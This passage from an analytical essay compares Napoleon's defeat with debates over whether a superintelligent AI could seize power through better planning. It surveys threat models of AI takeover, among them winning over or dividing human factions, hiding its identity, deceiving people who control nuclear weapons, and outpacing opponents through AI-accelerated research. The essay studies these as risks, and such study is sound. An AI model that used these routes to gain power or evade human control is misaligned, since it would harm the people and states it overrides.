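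Napoleon also had too few men to sustain heavy losses over a series of victories. At the end of May he had about 198,000 troops, with another 66,000 in training. On 16 June alone, when he won at Ligny and Ney fought a draw at Quatre Bras, the French lost between 12,000 and 16,000.

A battle is contingent if small changes could have reversed its result. An outcome is robust if it would probably have happened despite such changes. Suppose, for illustration, that Napoleon had an even chance of winning at Waterloo and would then have needed to win three more campaigns, also at even odds, to keep his throne. His chance of keeping it would have been 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. Certain victory at Waterloo would have raised that only to 1 in 8. The second row of the table shows the case in which a French victory at Waterloo instead had a 1 in 4 chance of breaking up the coalition and giving him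 peace at once.

| Chance of keeping his throne | Waterloo at even odds | Certain victory at Waterloo |
|---|---|---|
| The allies stay together | 6% | 12.5% |
| The allies split one time in four after a French victory | 17% | 34% |

Waterloo could have gone either way, and d'Erlon's march or Soult's delay may well have decided it. But Napoleon was more likely than not to fall whatever the result, so those accidents explain why he fell in June 1815 better than why he fell at all.

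The battle could still have mattered greatly in other ways. Labaree (2020), in *What If Napoleon Had Won at Waterloo?*, thinks a French victory would have changed European history up to the world wars, though he warns that long chains of counterfactuals become pure speculation. For example, if each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of holding. Sked's argument needs fewer steps, and the weakest is the assumption that the allies would have stayed together.

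## What the case shows about an artificial commander

The *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Writers on AI disagree about whether such a mind could take power from humanity through better planning alone.

Few of these writers discuss Napoleon by name. One exception, the CHACR collection on generalship, considers what AI could have done for him and Wellington. It concludes that AI might have given both men a faster and more reliable staff, "but it could not have been them". Most of the others argue about intelligence and power in general, and Napoleon's career is a way to check their claims.

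### The argument from friction

Applied to AI, the friction reading runs as follows:

1. Napoleon was much abler at war than his opponents.
2. He lost because of supply, chance and enemies who learned.
3. These hamper any commander who has to act in the physical world against people who respond.
4. So a superintelligent commander would probably fail to conquer the world by cleverness alone.

The first premise is roughly right, though Napoleon's early opponents were weak. The second leaves out his choice of wars, which did at least as much harm. Writers on AI have mostly argued about the third.

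Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose a general can defend only one of two passes and tosses a coin to choose. An attacker will then pick the open pass half the time, however skilled he is. An AI might find the best gamble available, but it could still lose. Weisiger's own example is the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, which could have ended in disaster if the French and British had understood it sooner.

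The coin toss protects the defender only if he knows that he has a choice to make. In 1805 Mack was still watching the Black Forest when Napoleon's army crossed the Danube behind him. The allies won in 1813 by retreating from Napoleon and attacking his marshals. This simple rule relied on numbers and room to retreat, not unpredictability, so it would probably have worked nearly as well if Napoleon had known about it. Their victory supports Weisiger's conclusion better than his argument about unpredictability does.

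He also expects opponents to concentrate on destroying whatever gives an AI-led army its advantage, so the army would need a constant supply of new equipment. Napoleon had the same difficulty with cavalry horses in 1813 and the Young Guard in 1814. Even a complete victory might not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus puts more weight on other people, including those on one's own side. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and depended on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Napoleon's customs officers cheated the Continental System in much the same way. Elkus fairly complains that only the humans meet friction in stories of AI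 takeover. But he concedes that his examples do not decisively refute those stories, and a good planner would expect people to cheat and allow for it.

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. He argued that physicists do not run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Napoleon's abdication fits this argument well, because he was probably as good a general in April 1814 as in February, but his marshals now refused to march.

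*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* replies that communities with more collective intelligence generally get their way at the expense of others. One of Patel's readers adds that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else. He therefore doubts that a lone schemer could take over, but he does not dispute that AI systems together could become very powerful.

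### The argument from human limits

The other side can also start from Napoleon:

1. With one body and one mind, he dominated most of Europe, and it took a coalition of all the other great powers to remove him.
2. He lost where he was absent, overloaded, tired or badly served.
3. An AI would not tire and could run many copies of itself.
4. So an AI no abler than Napoleon might succeed where he failed.

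The second premise is strong for the autumn of 1813 but weak for other periods. Illness explains little of Napoleon's fall, and he was rested and in full control when he decided to take over Spain and invade Russia.

Soldiers have noticed the advantage in the third premise. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that commanders get tired and need sleep, and suggests pairing them with an AI agent. CHACR grants that machines can keep going when people collapse from exhaustion, but doubts that machines could inspire soldiers. That limitation would matter less if the soldiers were also machines.

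The ability to copy an artificial commander would help even more than its stamina. In the simple model of the 1813 campaign, replacing one deputy with a second Napoleon turned his losses into a small gain of 2,100 men a round, and replacing both deputies raised the gain to 14,400. But if the allies also had commanders of his quality, every battle would be even, his expected gain would be zero, and the outcome of the war would again depend on the size of the armies.

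Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that drones, cyberdefence and other countermeasures against AI will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He writes that a country without it would be outsmarted at every turn, as in a war between humans and mice. He also fears that whoever leads in AI could pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

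Amodei also replies to Patel that today's autocrats depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, whereas an autocrat with an army of autonomous drones would not have that problem. With such an army, Napoleon could have ignored his marshals in 1814, as long as he could keep it supplied and repaired.

Edward Stringer, a retired senior officer in the Royal Air Force, doubts that armies should be looking for a Napoleon. In *The age of the genius general is over*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, he argues that the British military promotes officers who seem to have flashes of intuition, which encourages them to gamble and cover up mistakes. He thinks a team of people and machines might judge better than one gifted general. The Prussians did something similar without machines when they paired Blücher with Gneisenau. If Stringer is right, whoever reorganises to use AI well would gain, and that could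 be the weaker side. His best example is Ukraine, which has fought Russia with the help of civilian drones and data tools, although its peacetime defence budget was a twelfth of Britain's.

### Cause by cause

The table considers an AI that is trying to defeat human states, with people or machines as its forces.

| Cause | Part in Napoleon's fall | Would an AI share it? | What would be different |
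|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Large in Russia | Yes | It needs electricity and chips, and its forces need fuel, ammunition and spare parts |
| Disease | Large in Russia | Less | Human troops still fall ill; hostile software can infect machines |
| Distance | Large in Russia and Spain | Less | Messages travel almost instantly, but troops and supplies do not |
| Enemy learning | Large from 1809 | Yes | Opponents can use AI to learn faster |
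| Coalition | Decisive from August 1813 | Yes, if opponents see the threat in time | It might hide, or win over some of them first |
| Aims | Largest overall | In a new form | Its makers may give it the wrong goals, or a ruler may ignore its advice |
| Attention | Large in 1813 | Much less | Copies can each watch one front, but may share the same blind spots |
| Courier delay | Moderate | In a new form | Jamming and cyberattacks take the place of tired horses |
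| Subordinates | Large in 1813 | Less | Copies can share one plan; human officers can still misread it |
| Health | Small | In a new form | Power cuts and damaged data centres |
| Chance | Small overall, large at Waterloo | Yes | A good gamble can still fail |

Of the kinds of friction Napoleon faced, courier delay has changed the most. Messages between Smolensk and the Riga front were delayed by nearly six days, and all but about four hours of that was riding time, so a commander who thought faster would have saved almost no time. With radio, those four hours would be nearly the whole delay. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), from an American think tank, claims that AI is cutting some military decisions from days to minutes, so quick thinking is worth far more now than in 1812. But a corps marching from Smolensk to Riga at 25 kilometres a day would still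 need about three weeks.

Fast communications are also a target. The same report warns that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) recommends testing AI-assisted staffs against such attacks. In the CHACR collection, General Riley worries that an enemy could also design deceptions to attract an AI's algorithms.

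Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives an older example of false information. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, so units exaggerated the count. Gallitelli retells an invented story in which Pentagon officials feed all their figures into a computer in 1967 and ask when they will win. It replies that they won in 1965. A better computer would have detected more contradictions, but it would still have needed accurate reports.

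Human subordinates could be as much trouble for an AI as they were for Napoleon. Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may become the agents of advanced AI systems. They would then be in Ney's position at Bautzen, following instructions without knowing their purpose. If the AI's reasoning were too strange for them to understand, even a full explanation might not help.

Aims are the hardest cause to assess. Amodei thinks a state could use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to advise it on strategy. Bismarck, who led Prussia in three short wars between 1864 and 1871, is a good model because, unlike Napoleon, he knew when to stop. But Napoleon had good advice and still invaded Russia, even though Caulaincourt had told him that Alexander would not give in. A ruler could ignore an AI adviser in the same way.

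Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that choosing goals and deciding what matters in war remain human work, because computers do not care about anything. That would leave Napoleon's worst weakness, his choice of goals, in place. An AI acting for itself would have no ruler to overrule it, but even if it chose its means well, it could still pursue a goal that gave everyone else a reason to unite against it.

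### What present systems can do

Today's AI is still uneven as a planner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded half the time at tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but four times in five only at tasks of about 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If it had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the second figure would have been about 93 minutes, so it also failed surprisingly often at short tasks. Progress has been fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50 per cent figure has doubled every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty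 and colleagues (2026), warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve at work that a computer can check, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations they designed useful. Choosing where to attack is closer to work that a computer cannot check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real work than the benchmarks suggest. However, developers already build systems in which many AI agents exchange messages and divide a job, so coordination among many agents is already possible, at least for a narrow task.

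### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

People who expect an AI to succeed have better precedents than Napoleon. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three men who conquered far more than their numbers should have allowed:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and went on to capture its capital.
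- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors' technology was better than their enemies', but not by enough to explain the results. He adds that they were more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, probably because their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only a modest advantage, and that an AI might do so by advising one group of humans against another.

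Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. When critics pointed out how much disease had helped the Spaniards, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long books on the subject. His best answer to the critics is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and he had better ships.

Local allies did most of the fighting for Cortés. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these allies hated Aztec rule and did not expect the Spaniards to replace it. Cortés was in effect leading a coalition against the strongest power in the region. By 1813 Napoleon was in the Aztecs' position, as the strongest power facing a coalition. Earlier he too had gained by dividing his neighbours, as when Bavaria and Württemberg took his side.

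The conquistadors also gave their enemies little time to learn. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting, whereas Austria fought Napoleon in four wars before it helped to beat him in a fifth. The Incas did learn enough to wipe out four columns of Spanish reinforcements when Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, rebelled, but he could not retake the capital. An AI that moved as fast as Pizarro might win before its opponents understood it, but if it took fifteen years, they would have time to copy its methods.

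### Arguing from one famous case

Three successful conquests and one failure show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nine in ten commanders as able as Napoleon would eventually fall and that only half would. Learning that Napoleon fell should raise their confidence in the nine-in-ten figure from 50 to about 64 per cent. Even this modest increase assumes that nobody picked the case because of how it ended. Someone who started with Genghis Khan, who died with his empire still growing, would draw the opposite lesson.

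Napoleon also kept going back to war. A commander who wins nine campaigns in ten has only about a one in three chance of winning ten in a row. His record is therefore better evidence about the danger of fighting repeatedly than about the chance of winning once. An AI that needed only one campaign would face less of this danger.

A bigger difficulty is that Napoleon's advantage over other generals may be much smaller than a superintelligence's advantage over people. By Arsht's figures, Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles, and an average general with the same numbers of men would have won about 21. That is a large advantage for one human over another, but a person has a far larger one over a mouse. If a superintelligence were that far ahead of us, Napoleon's failure would tell us little about its chances.

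Lanchester's square law, an old formula for combat, gives an idea of how much a general's ability might have to make up for a lack of soldiers. It calculates an army's strength as the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. Napoleon was outnumbered about four and a half to one in early 1814, so each of his soldiers would have needed to be about 20 times as effective as an allied soldier for the armies to be equally strong. Gallitelli reports serious doubts about using the law for real battles, and Napoleon improved his odds by attacking one part of the enemy at a time. Still, no general could make his soldiers 20 times as effective as enemies who also had muskets.

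Napoleon's career provides almost no evidence about a commander who can also invent weapons. He fought with much the same weapons as his enemies, and when he wanted a machine to spin flax, he had to offer a prize and hope that someone else would invent it. Amodei expects powerful AI to do research, so one country's drones could become far better than everyone else's. Weisiger replies that opponents would find countermeasures, as both sides have against drones in Ukraine, and that depends on how quickly they can catch up.

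Napoleon's lead shrank as Austria and Prussia copied him, but the leader in AI might pull away. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because it was using AI to develop them. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. A company that worked at double its rivals' pace for two years would gain a lead equal to two years of their work, though its rivals can use AI to speed up too.

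Even the size of a lead is hard to judge from test scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that AI models progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lindsay goes further and puts the chance that AI will surpass people at everything by 2041 at almost zero. Present weaknesses in AI judgement give his forecast some support, but they are weak evidence for what will happen that far ahead.

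Napoleon's enemies knew who he was and usually where he was. The allied rule of 1813 worked because generals could find out whether they were facing him. Amodei suggests that an AI-assisted takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never give other countries a moment when they could see what was happening and respond. He also worries that AI could find nuclear submarines or deceive the people who control nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks no rational government would risk attacking a nuclear power when a single surviving weapon could do intolerable harm. If he is right, nuclear states have a protection that Prussia lacked in 1806, but it would help them only against an attack they could recognise and trace.

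The great powers did not unite against Napoleon until 1813, though he was an obvious enemy, so they might take even longer to unite against one they could not identify. But an AI that hid could not give orders in its own name, as Napoleon did, and every person it bribed or deceived might expose it.
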